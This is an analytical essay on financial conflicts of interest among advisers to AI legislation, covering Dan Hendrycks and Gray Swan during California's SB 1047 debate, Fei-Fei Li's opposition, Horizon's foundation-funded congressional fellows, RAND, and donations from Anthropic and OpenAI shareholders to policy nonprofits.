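The Assembly's privacy committee made third-party audits compulsory in June, four weeks before Gray Swan's launch. The version that the Senate passed in May had not required them. Committee staff listed the change among the committee's own amendments and did not say who had suggested it. A sponsor could have, since committee staff often talk to sponsors. But the same committee added compulsory audits to Wiener's next AI bill in July 2025, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records. The CAIS Action Fund was no longer a sponsor by then, so the committee apparently wanted audits for its own reasons.

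Whether Gray Swan could have sold these audits depends partly on what they involved. Under the final text, the auditor had to assess whether the developer had complied with its safety duties, examine its internal controls, list any failures and sign the report. Hendrycks compared this to the work of the accounting firm PwC: "did you actually do the stuff you said you did". He contrasted it with audits of whether a lab's testing was good enough, which are closer to Gray Swan's expertise.

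The comparison is mostly fair, but the bill also required developers to take "reasonable care" in how they tested for danger. An auditor could hardly certify that without judging the tests. The audit section did not exclude companies like Gray Swan, and it left the detailed rules to a state agency. Still, a company that had sold testing tools to a lab would have been a poor independent auditor of that lab.

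Gray Swan was more likely to sell testing tools than audits. Pirate Wires argued that a firm like PwC could audit a lab only by using data that a tool like Shade, one of Gray Swan's first two products, had already collected. The argument about tool sales is stronger than the one about audits. Every version of the bill in the table required at least some developers to test their models, so the bill could have brought Gray Swan customers even when outside audits were optional.

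There would have been few customers, because the bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. In June 2024, committee staff wrote that the threshold was about ten times the computing power behind any existing model. But even a few customers can matter a great deal to a start-up. Pirate Wires reported that Gray Swan had a British government contract worth about £129,000. If one lab had spent 1% of the $100 million minimum on outside testing tools, that would have been $1 million, roughly six times the value of the British contract.

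### When the story broke

Gray Swan announced its launch on Tuesday 16 July 2024, and by the next day Hendrycks was answering critics on X. The first full report, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024), appeared in Pirate Wires that Friday. One copy of the article is dated 19 June, but the publisher's own site gives 19 July (Pirate Wires, 2024). The June date must be wrong, because the article mentions Hendrycks's testimony to the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July.

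Hendrycks testified for the bill two weeks before the company launched, and the company announced his divestment six days after the report appeared. The month of the report affects how his conduct looks. If it had appeared in June, he would have testified after a public accusation and then kept his shares for another three weeks.

His first replies were narrower. He wrote that it was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan to offer the audits in the bill, and that as an adviser he had no part in any such effort. Pirate Wires reasonably objected that the company's website called him "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", and that a statement about present plans doesn't rule out later ones.

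On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it took no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditor and had a business model "independent from the provisions of the bill". It said Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

On the standard definition, Hendrycks had an actual conflict of interest, not just the appearance of one, because he owned part of a company whose sales the bill could increase while he led an organisation advising on the bill. This is not evidence about his motives. The claim about the business model is also hard to accept in full, since a legal duty to test models would tend to raise demand for testing tools, whatever the seller had planned.

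It is unclear what Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was worth. Astral Codex Ten first wrote that he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity to end the dispute. It then corrected this in a footnote, which said that the Gray Swan shares were worth far less and that the $20 million was equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that Hendrycks says he turned down. In its statement, Gray Swan did not give the shares' value or say who would receive them. This makes it hard to judge how much the stake might have tempted Hendrycks or how much he sacrificed by giving it up.

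### Which remedy fitted which tie

Divestment was the right remedy for Hendrycks's shares. Disclosure alone would have left him promoting a bill that might enrich him, and he could not easily have recused himself from the main legislative project of the organisation he ran. But he divested late, after he had testified to the committee and senators had voted. Gray Swan was still keeping its existence quiet then, which may explain why he did not mention it in public, but he could have told Wiener's office in confidence. There is no mention of any such earlier disclosure in Gray Swan's statement or in the posts that Pirate Wires quoted.

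Hendrycks still had a weaker tie to Gray Swan through his unpaid role there. He no longer gained if the company grew, but he had founded it with colleagues and presumably wished them well. Disclosing this tie was enough, perhaps with a promise not to help draft any rules on who could be an auditor.

Divestment did not change CAIS's funding. Pirate Wires reported that CAIS had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with its own links to AI labs. A foundation that funds a group because it shares the group's fears about AI doesn't obviously profit when a bill passes, but the grants could still discourage CAIS from changing its mind about those fears. The sensible response was for CAIS to disclose the grants to legislators, and for legislators to also hear from people with other funders.

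Hendrycks had been xAI's safety adviser since 2023. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) describes the position as independent, with a symbolic $1 salary and no equity. But the National Academies' rule on current employment applies whatever the salary, and xAI was the kind of company the bill would regulate. If the role counted as employment, it could have kept him off an Academies committee on the subject even after he had given up Gray Swan.

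It isn't clear which way that tie might have biased his advice. The bill would have imposed costs on xAI, which gave the company a reason to oppose it, but xAI supported it and Musk praised it in public. Astral Codex Ten guessed that Hendrycks deserved much of the credit for Musk's support, in which case the adviser influenced the company rather than the reverse. A competitor might reply that the same duties would also have burdened xAI's larger rivals. The role was at least public, since TIME had profiled Hendrycks as xAI's adviser. He could have stayed out of anything that treated xAI differently from its competitors. The Pirate Wires article did not mention xAI.

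Hendrycks's conviction that AI might cause human extinction is a bias, not a conflict of interest. The only remedy needed was to hear from people who disagreed, and the bill had many opponents.

Little suggests that the shares changed CAIS's advice. CAIS had campaigned on extinction risk before Wiener asked for help, and the committee made audits compulsory. The start date for audits was also moved two years earlier, apparently in August, after Hendrycks had announced that he would give up the shares. If his stake had been the main reason for the audit clause, one might have expected the clause to weaken once he had nothing to gain from it. This is suggestive at most, because a sponsor that had defended audits all year could not have dropped them in August without looking guilty, and nobody outside the drafting meetings knows what CAIS asked for in them.

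### Fei-Fei Li and the opponents

In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", published a commentary in Fortune against SB 1047. She called the bill "well-meaning" but warned that its penalties and its restrictions on open-source models, which anyone may download and modify, would harm innovation across the country. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, promoted the commentary in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which introduced Li as a professor and co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute.

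Li was also the co-founder and chief executive of World Labs, an AI start-up. According to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, World Labs raised $230 million in initial funding led by Andreessen Horowitz and two other venture firms. Andreessen Horowitz was campaigning hard against the bill. Astral Codex Ten quoted a complaint that neither Fortune nor the members of Congress who cited Li's commentary, among them Nancy Pelosi, had mentioned the company or its backer. The connection was public, although few people look up an author's investors before they read an opinion piece. A reader commenting on a post by the AI researcher Marcus linked to a 17 July report in The Verge that named Andreessen Horowitz as an investor.

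The bill probably posed little direct threat to World Labs. The final text would have covered the company only if it spent more than $100 million on computing to train a single model, which was over 43% of its initial funding, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) a model that the bill already covered. Li's interest was indirect, because her company depended on investors who wanted the bill to fail, and it belonged to the start-up sector that she argued the bill would hurt. Hendrycks's interest was also indirect, because the bill would have regulated Gray Swan's potential customers and not Gray Swan. The passage in Astral Codex Ten described World Labs as a billion-dollar company, so Li's stake was probably worth much more than Hendrycks's.

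Hendrycks and Li differed mainly in how much influence they had over the bill's text. Hendrycks's organisation advised the bill's author in private, while Li published an argument that anybody could answer. The AI researcher Gary Marcus answered it within days in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, writing that the bill did not say what she claimed about developers' liability and that she had offered no real alternative. A sentence about World Labs and its investors would have been enough disclosure for an opinion piece, and it would be unreasonable to expect someone to sell her company before writing one. On the day of the veto, Newsom gave Li a more influential role by naming her among the experts who would advise the state on AI, and that role called for more than a brief disclosure.

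Li's tie doesn't settle whether she was right about the bill. One common complaint, which the passage in Astral Codex Ten also attributed to her, was that the bill's "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI. By June the committee had narrowed the shutdown duty to exclude copies outside the developer's control, and its staff told open-source developers they could "rest easy". But that draft applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to copies and modified versions of a model. The final text applied them to the original model too. The objection was wrong about what the bill would do, but the earlier drafting gave it some basis.

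Andreessen Horowitz posed a different problem because it was a venture capital firm with AI investments and plainly not a neutral adviser. Its basic interest therefore needed no disclosure. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, by Brice (2024), describes the firm's partner Martin Casado as a particularly forceful opponent in a "winning crusade". By December, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation on regulation. Disclosure would have been needed only where the firm's interest reached the public through someone else, such as an academic whose company it had funded.

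The opponents registered with the Assembly committee included TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Software and Information Industry Association. Committee staff called these industry-funded nonprofits "industry trade associations". From that label, legislators could tell roughly whom the groups spoke for, but not which companies paid them how much. Those details would have been useful in reading the Chamber of Progress's letter, in which the group argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest AI developers. Three of the largest, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed the bill.

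The trade associations also gave some good technical advice, though they had an interest in the outcome. An early version of the bill exempted developers from most duties if they could show, before training a model, that it would lack dangerous capabilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "catch-22", since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Committee staff quoted the point at length and agreed with it. The committee then removed the exemption, which the Chamber surely did not want, so every developer of a large model had to assess its risks.

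### What legislators could see

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis in April and the Assembly privacy committee's in June named the bill's sponsors, supporters and opponents, as is usual in California. Neither appears to have mentioned Open Philanthropy's grants, Hendrycks's role at xAI or his shares in Gray Swan. Staff could hardly have known about the shares while the company was operating in secret.

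The list also lacked information about the bill's supporters, which included start-ups, venture firms and AI safety research groups such as Redwood Research and FAR AI. Any supporter that sold safety testing, or hoped to, would have had much the same interest as Gray Swan, but legislators could not identify one from the list.

Hearings added little information about financial interests. At the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, the chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes each. Other witnesses were to give their name, organisation and position on the bill, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). In his instructions, Kalra did not ask witnesses about money. The final votes came about five weeks after Hendrycks announced his divestment, so members could take it into account, but they had to learn of it from the press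 or from lobbyists on either side.

Private money did come up in the April analysis, in connection with CalCompute, a computing cluster for which the bill allowed the state to accept private donations. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, warned that gifts from large technology companies could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture" and wanted limits on donors' influence. Committee staff printed the warning in full and suggested that Wiener strengthen the transparency rules for the cluster. The final bill also required members of a new oversight board to be free of "direct and indirect external influence". A legislature that could write those rules could also have asked the people advising it on the bill who funded them and whether they owned part of any company the bill would affect.

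## Congressional fellows paid by a foundation

A nonprofit can place an adviser inside a congressional office and pay the adviser's salary, whereas CAIS advised Senator Wiener from outside his office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity founded in 2022, places specialists in AI and biotechnology this way. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a foundation funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation had close ties to two AI labs when Horizon's fellows began arriving in Congress.

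### How a fellow reaches an office

Open Philanthropy started the fellowship before Horizon existed. In its 2021 call for applicants, Open Philanthropy offered training in policy work, help in finding a host and up to two years' pay. Fellows in Congress could expect to research technology policy, brief members and draft legislation. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had been an OpenAI contractor for a few months, ran the project and turned it into a separate charity after the first round, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

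Horizon selects the fellows and gives them about ten weeks of part-time training. They then talk to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and a placement goes ahead if both sides want it. Horizon pays the salary, which was $105,000 a year for most fellows in 2023. The host decides what the fellow works on and supervises the work. Opportunity Desk describes a similar arrangement for the 2026 cohort.

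An office therefore gets a full-time specialist at no cost, and Horizon has no formal say over what the specialist does there. But Horizon chooses the candidates and what they learn before they arrive. Any influence it has on policy probably comes through those two choices.

### What the rules allow

Press accounts usually cite the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for these placements. The Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from state governments, universities and some nonprofits, including those that mainly offer governments research, advice or education. That fits a fellow at the Department of Defense but doesn't obviously fit one in a senator's office, because Title 5 of the U.S. Code excludes members' offices and committees from its definition of a federal agency. The definition does include a few bodies that serve Congress, and it still lists the Office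 of Technology Assessment, which closed three decades ago. Congressional fellows seem to depend instead on the rules of each chamber.

In 1977 a House commission concluded that private companies and individuals should not pay for the House's official business. The House banned private subsidies for members' offices, and a committee then interpreted the ban to cover free labour as well as money. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) reprints a 1990 letter that sets out an exception for fellows. An outside organisation may pay a fellow if the programme mainly serves the fellow's education and gives no "undue advantage to special interests". The member should not assign the fellow any duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor.

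Horizon fits this exception a little awkwardly. The letter describes mid-career people who keep drawing their usual salary from their employer, whereas Horizon recruits people specifically to place them. Zwetsloot's main argument for the programme is that government lacks expertise, so supplying it benefits the office. The fellows presumably learn a great deal too, since most have never worked in policy. It is less clear what counts as an indirect benefit to the sponsor, because the letter doesn't mention donors. If the sponsor is Horizon alone, almost any work on AI is allowed, but if its donors count as well, much of that work may not be.

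The Senate also requires fellows and their supervisors to report who pays the fellow and how much, according to *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Tim Stretton's statement to a House committee during the COVID-19 pandemic. People could read the forms only by visiting a Senate office, and the House collected none. Stretton works for the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog group that criticised the National Academies' conflict rules.

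### What Politico reported in 2023

In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI, when Blumenthal wanted the government to license advanced AI developers. Other fellows had gone to the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and three federal departments. Photographs from one of Schumer's closed forums showed at least two fellows.

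Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. The table lists the foundation's main ties to the labs. Politico's article is the source for all of them except Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which accompanied the 2017 grant.

| Tie | Who might gain financially |
|---|---|
| $30 million grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Nobody at the foundation, which received no shares |
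| Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, on OpenAI's board, 2017–2021 | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Moskovitz's part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic, 2021 | Moskovitz, who promised to put any returns into philanthropy |
| Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, on Anthropic's board | Nobody, according to the foundation |
| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder | Karnofsky's household |

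Moskovitz's investment and Karnofsky's marriage are the clearest financial interests here. Neither man worked for Horizon or supervised a fellow. The foundation's long-standing worry that AI could cause a catastrophe is a bias in the sense used in science advice, and it probably explains the grants better than any hope of profit.

Horizon itself had a tie to an AI lab, which Politico didn't mention. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces the charity's 2022 tax return, which lists Helen Toner as secretary of a three-member board. Toner was also a director of OpenAI at the time. The return lists one independent director, who must be Toner because the other two were Horizon's paid executives. For tax purposes, independence depends on a director's dealings with the charity, so a seat on a lab's board doesn't affect it.

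### Stretton's objection and Horizon's reply

Stretton told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or educate lawmakers on topics from which their backers might gain. He called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said that the foundation had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, and that neither it nor its funders had financial motives.

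The remark about industry was overstated. Horizon is a charity, and its money came from a foundation whose main donor had a stake in one lab. But Horizon replied mostly by describing its intentions, and under the standard definition a conflict of interest can exist regardless of intent.

The claim about screening is only partly convincing. The 2021 call sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Politico also found a document from August 2022 that said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Interest in catastrophic risk tends to go with a belief that catastrophe is likely, so the applicants probably leaned that way even if nobody tested their opinions.

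Levine's account of the foundation keeping its distance is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 call for applications, in which Open Philanthropy wrote that outside advisers would "help us" review applications. The foundation had to agree to any extension of a fellowship too. Zwetsloot's team may have made all these decisions in the foundation's name, since Levine said they were working as its consultants, but an applicant in 2021 would still have thought Open Philanthropy was choosing the fellows.

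A strict version of Stretton's rule would keep AI fellows away from the subject they came to work on, because the foundations that pay for them nearly always care about AI policy. Stretton answered this objection in his testimony by saying that fellowships exist to educate the fellows, not to provide Congress with free labour.

POGO ran its own congressional fellowship along those lines in 2018 and 2019. It published each stipend, and fellows agreed not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. POGO staff discussed only employment matters with them, and some fellows had to sell assets or stay out of particular work. Stretton said these rules caused no undue burden. Such rules would be harder to apply for a funder whose interests cover all of AI, but Horizon's fellows could stay out of provisions that would treat one lab differently from its competitors, such as the criteria for a licence.

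Even then, it is not obvious which position on licensing would have served the backers. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden those two companies and help smaller ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

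### What would show influence

Politico established that the fellows were working in congressional offices and that some appeared to be working on AI bills. Young's spokesperson said that the fellow in his office had little to do with AI policy. A Senate Commerce aide said that the committee's fellow had worked largely on matters related to the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. Both had an interest in playing down the fellows' role, but their answers are specific enough to check. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

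Showing that the funding changed a bill would require different evidence, such as a clause a fellow drafted that contradicted the office's earlier position, or messages about the bill between the fellow and a funder. Nobody seems to have published either.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a similar case about export controls on AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon's own profiles also mentioned two other fellows' work on export controls.

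The sequence of events in Banks's office is weak evidence, because national security hawks support export controls too. An office that already wanted these controls would have good reason to pick a fellow who knew about chips. The Examiner also reported that some fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI and against heavy regulation.

Researchers could learn more by comparing the later AI bills of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that wanted one and missed out. More offices want fellows than can get them. According to Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had 100 offices interested in 30 congressional fellows in 2019. A difference between the two groups would suggest that fellows influence bills. To show that the funder has an influence, researchers would also have to compare Horizon's fellows with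 those of programmes that had other donors.

### Older fellowships have the same problem

Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups, including AAAS and TechCongress, also fund congressional fellows, but the older programmes' record is not very reassuring. In 2015 and 2016, a fellow from Sandia National Laboratories, which a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran for the government, worked for the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee while Sandia paid the salary. A senator thanked the fellow by name for work on an energy bill that would affect the national laboratories. Sandia had a more direct interest in that bill than Horizon had in any of the AI bills, though Stretton conceded that the fellow might have avoided the parts affecting the laboratories.

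POGO also found that Senate offices often ignored the disclosure rules. About 16% of the fellows' reports filed between 1988 and 2016 omitted the source of the fellow's pay. In one programme, 76% of the fellows who had worked in the Senate had no paperwork on file there.

Some of the completed forms were misleading. One fellow listed AAAS as the source of pay when the money came from IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation that promotes its members' interests. Forms from the first cohort of Horizon fellows could have the same gap, because Open Philanthropy said in its 2021 call that some fellows would be paid through a think tank or partner organisation. If a partner pays the salary, the form may correctly name the partner but omit the original donor.

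### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, faced similar accusations in the same year. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for work on AI risks, and in May it gave $10 million for work on biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. In September he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to help oversee the company. RAND said it had reviewed the role for conflicts and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee". Even without shares, he had a conflict of obligation, because he had a duty to Anthropic while he was advising Congress to license companies like it.

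On 19 April 2023, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND told Politico that the document was not yet final.

The draft was unfinished, as many in policy work are, but it had already reached the people it was meant to persuade. Staffers got a RAND expert's advice without the review that a RAND report would normally get, and opponents of licensing could not respond to a document they hadn't seen. These problems are a better reason for concern than the grant. Alstott had circulated the proposal by the middle of the month in which Open Philanthropy made the grant, so the foundation may have funded people who already agreed with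 it.

The evidence that RAND influenced policy is stronger than the evidence that Horizon did. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. As chief executive, Matheny had some reason to exaggerate to his staff, but he was also in a good position to know. He and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, which may have helped RAND more than the grants did. None of this shows that the grants changed RAND's advice.

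In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They questioned how NIST would choose outside groups to fund for AI safety research, and whether work in the field got enough outside criticism. RAND was reportedly among the expected recipients. The committee, which had itself hosted a Horizon fellow, was asking for an open process, which would have been a sensible demand whoever funded RAND.

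### Horizon since 2023

Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. For 2022, the share appears to be 100%. Horizon's revenue that year was $11,937,990. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile drawn from tax filings, lists grants of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Together, the two grants equal Horizon's 2022 revenue, although Grantable dates the larger one to 2023.

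Horizon's funding was harder to trace by 2024, when its revenue was $13.1 million. The two largest grants that Grantable lists for that year were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations manage donor-advised funds, and their grants account for more than 80% of the year's revenue. The public record doesn't name the original donors, who could be Moskovitz, lab employees or people with no stake in AI.

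Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, though that policy wouldn't exclude an individual who owns shares in a lab. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon also refuses donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Horizon's tax return says it applies conflict-of-interest policies when it selects fellows. Its savings may protect it better than either donor policy. At the end of 2024 it had $20 million in assets and was spending $5.2 million a year, so it could lose a major donor and carry on for several years.

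Horizon's hosts have become more bipartisan. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated recommendation to donors, put the total number of fellows at more than 50 and reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Once an office hires a former fellow, Horizon stops paying the salary and the Senate's fellowship forms no longer apply, but the office may keep a staff member whom Horizon chose and trained.

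The programme is still growing. Applications for fellowships starting in 2027 closed on 30 August 2026, according to Rutgers. Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator that offers funding and contacts to people moving into AI policy (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026).

Zwetsloot says he would welcome Congress making such programmes unnecessary, but it has done little towards that. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is* that in October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to recruit an AI fellow directly to his personal staff. An office that hires its own specialist can consider candidates outside Horizon's pool, and if it also pays the salary, no outside donor is involved.

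## Nonprofits funded by AI companies and their shareholders

Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, one of several ties behind Horizon's first congressional fellows, has since become far more valuable. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). AI money now reaches policy nonprofits from foundations and individuals with shares in the labs, from the OpenAI Foundation, and from the companies themselves.

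### Who holds Moskovitz's Anthropic shares?

Moskovitz funds more AI safety nonprofits than anyone else, mainly through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of that is a one-off increase for global health charities, according to the technology news site TNW in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

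Coefficient now also raises money from other donors. It runs separate funds for subjects such as AI safety and animal welfare, and invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join them, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* A nonprofit with a Coefficient grant might therefore be spending a lab employee's money without having dealt with that employee. The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's primary funder.

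Most of Coefficient's money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2023 Good Ventures made 464 grants worth $357.5 million, according to Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Three of these grants, worth $40.2 million together (about 11% of the total), went to Horizon, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, all of which supply Congress with expertise.

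Good Ventures' published tax filings don't settle whether it owns the Anthropic shares, though it is the obvious candidate. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* put the stake at a reported $500 million and described the recipient only as "his charity".

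The newest return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. The next return should be more useful because private foundations, unlike most charities, must publish the names of their large donors. If the shares went to another kind of nonprofit, the public may never see a record of the gift.

Bass (2026), a commentator on X, gave a much larger figure, writing that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and that this is most of its portfolio, but cited no filing for either claim. The amount is not absurd, since the Times also thought the stake would be worth billions, but it is suspiciously close to the foundation's total net assets of $7.76 billion in June 2024. Even if Bass were right about the amount and the owner, the shares would make up about half of the foundation's assets, rather than most, if the rest had stayed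 at its 2024 level.

Giving the shares away remedied the couple's personal conflict of interest, much as divestment did for Dan Hendrycks, but it did less to resolve the conflicts of the organisations they fund. If Moskovitz and Tuna direct the nonprofit that now owns the shares, its grant budget rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. Until someone names that nonprofit, a Coefficient grantee won't know whether its funder owns lab shares if a legislator asks.

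The Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, have also bought Anthropic shares, and both fund groups that work on technology policy. Any concern that a funder's shares compromise Coefficient's grantees therefore applies to these groups too.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard valued that promise at $112 billion at the price of the share offering, which implies the founders own about $20 billion each on average. Many employees also plan to give, but they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. So little of this money has arrived yet, and Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith he had "basically no idea" how much would come through his organisation.

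Some donations from Anthropic's employees will probably go to groups that check the company's work. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to recommend that large labs have their safety claims reviewed by outsiders with no financial interest in the company under review. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, then pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Such a reviewer would own no shares in Anthropic but would be funded by people who do, many of them Anthropic employees.

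Nonprofits have different rules about this money. METR, the evaluator, refuses gifts from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on donations from lab employees, according to Transformer. This is relevant to legislative advice because CAIS's lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047 and FAR AI had supported it.

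Donors can shape the advice legislators hear by choosing whom to fund, without changing anyone's mind. Transformer expected evaluators and technical safety researchers to receive substantial donations from Anthropic's staff. It expected little to go to PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, or to industry-friendly groups such as the Abundance Institute. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder may also turn down a campaign group because it thinks the campaign won't work, and the rejection alone doesn't show why. Whatever the reason, if people who want to stop AI development can't afford an office in Washington, legislators will hear a narrower range of advice, even if every adviser they meet is sincere.

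Some of the criticism comes from inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Many of these donors belong to it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the movement's forum, asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it. Ordinary US charities don't have to publish their donors' names, so outsiders might not notice if this happened.

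Anthropic is also setting up its own fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the valuation of the public offering. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value grows by half. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, and it may make large donations to nonprofits.

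Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's equity will pay for lobbying or political giving. The fund can still pay a think tank for nonpartisan research on an AI bill, which doesn't legally count as lobbying. Anthropic has also committed $150 million to placing 1,000 fellows inside nonprofits, according to TNW. A policy group that hosted one would get in-kind support from Anthropic, much as a congressional office gets free labour from Horizon.

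### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26% of the business. That stake was worth roughly $130 billion when The Chronicle of Philanthropy published *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, but little of this was cash. The foundation had recently given $40.5 million in a round of grants whose recipients included civic groups, and it plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026.

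The OpenAI Foundation's financial interest is much clearer than Coefficient's, since nearly all its wealth is in one company. If a law cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose $6.5 billion on a $130 billion stake, more than six times what it planned to spend this year. It also has a duty to govern the company, so it can't claim to be a distant shareholder. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of OpenAI's critics, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The coalition's members also had reason to worry because OpenAI had subpoenaed nonprofit critics during litigation over its restructuring. A group that depends on the foundation's grants might hesitate to join those critics, even if it agrees with them about a bill.

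Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation fund some of the same subjects, and Berger says they share notes. One nonprofit could therefore receive money from people with stakes in two rival labs. That would give it some protection if a bill favoured one lab over the other, but none if a bill hurt the whole industry, since both funders would lose.

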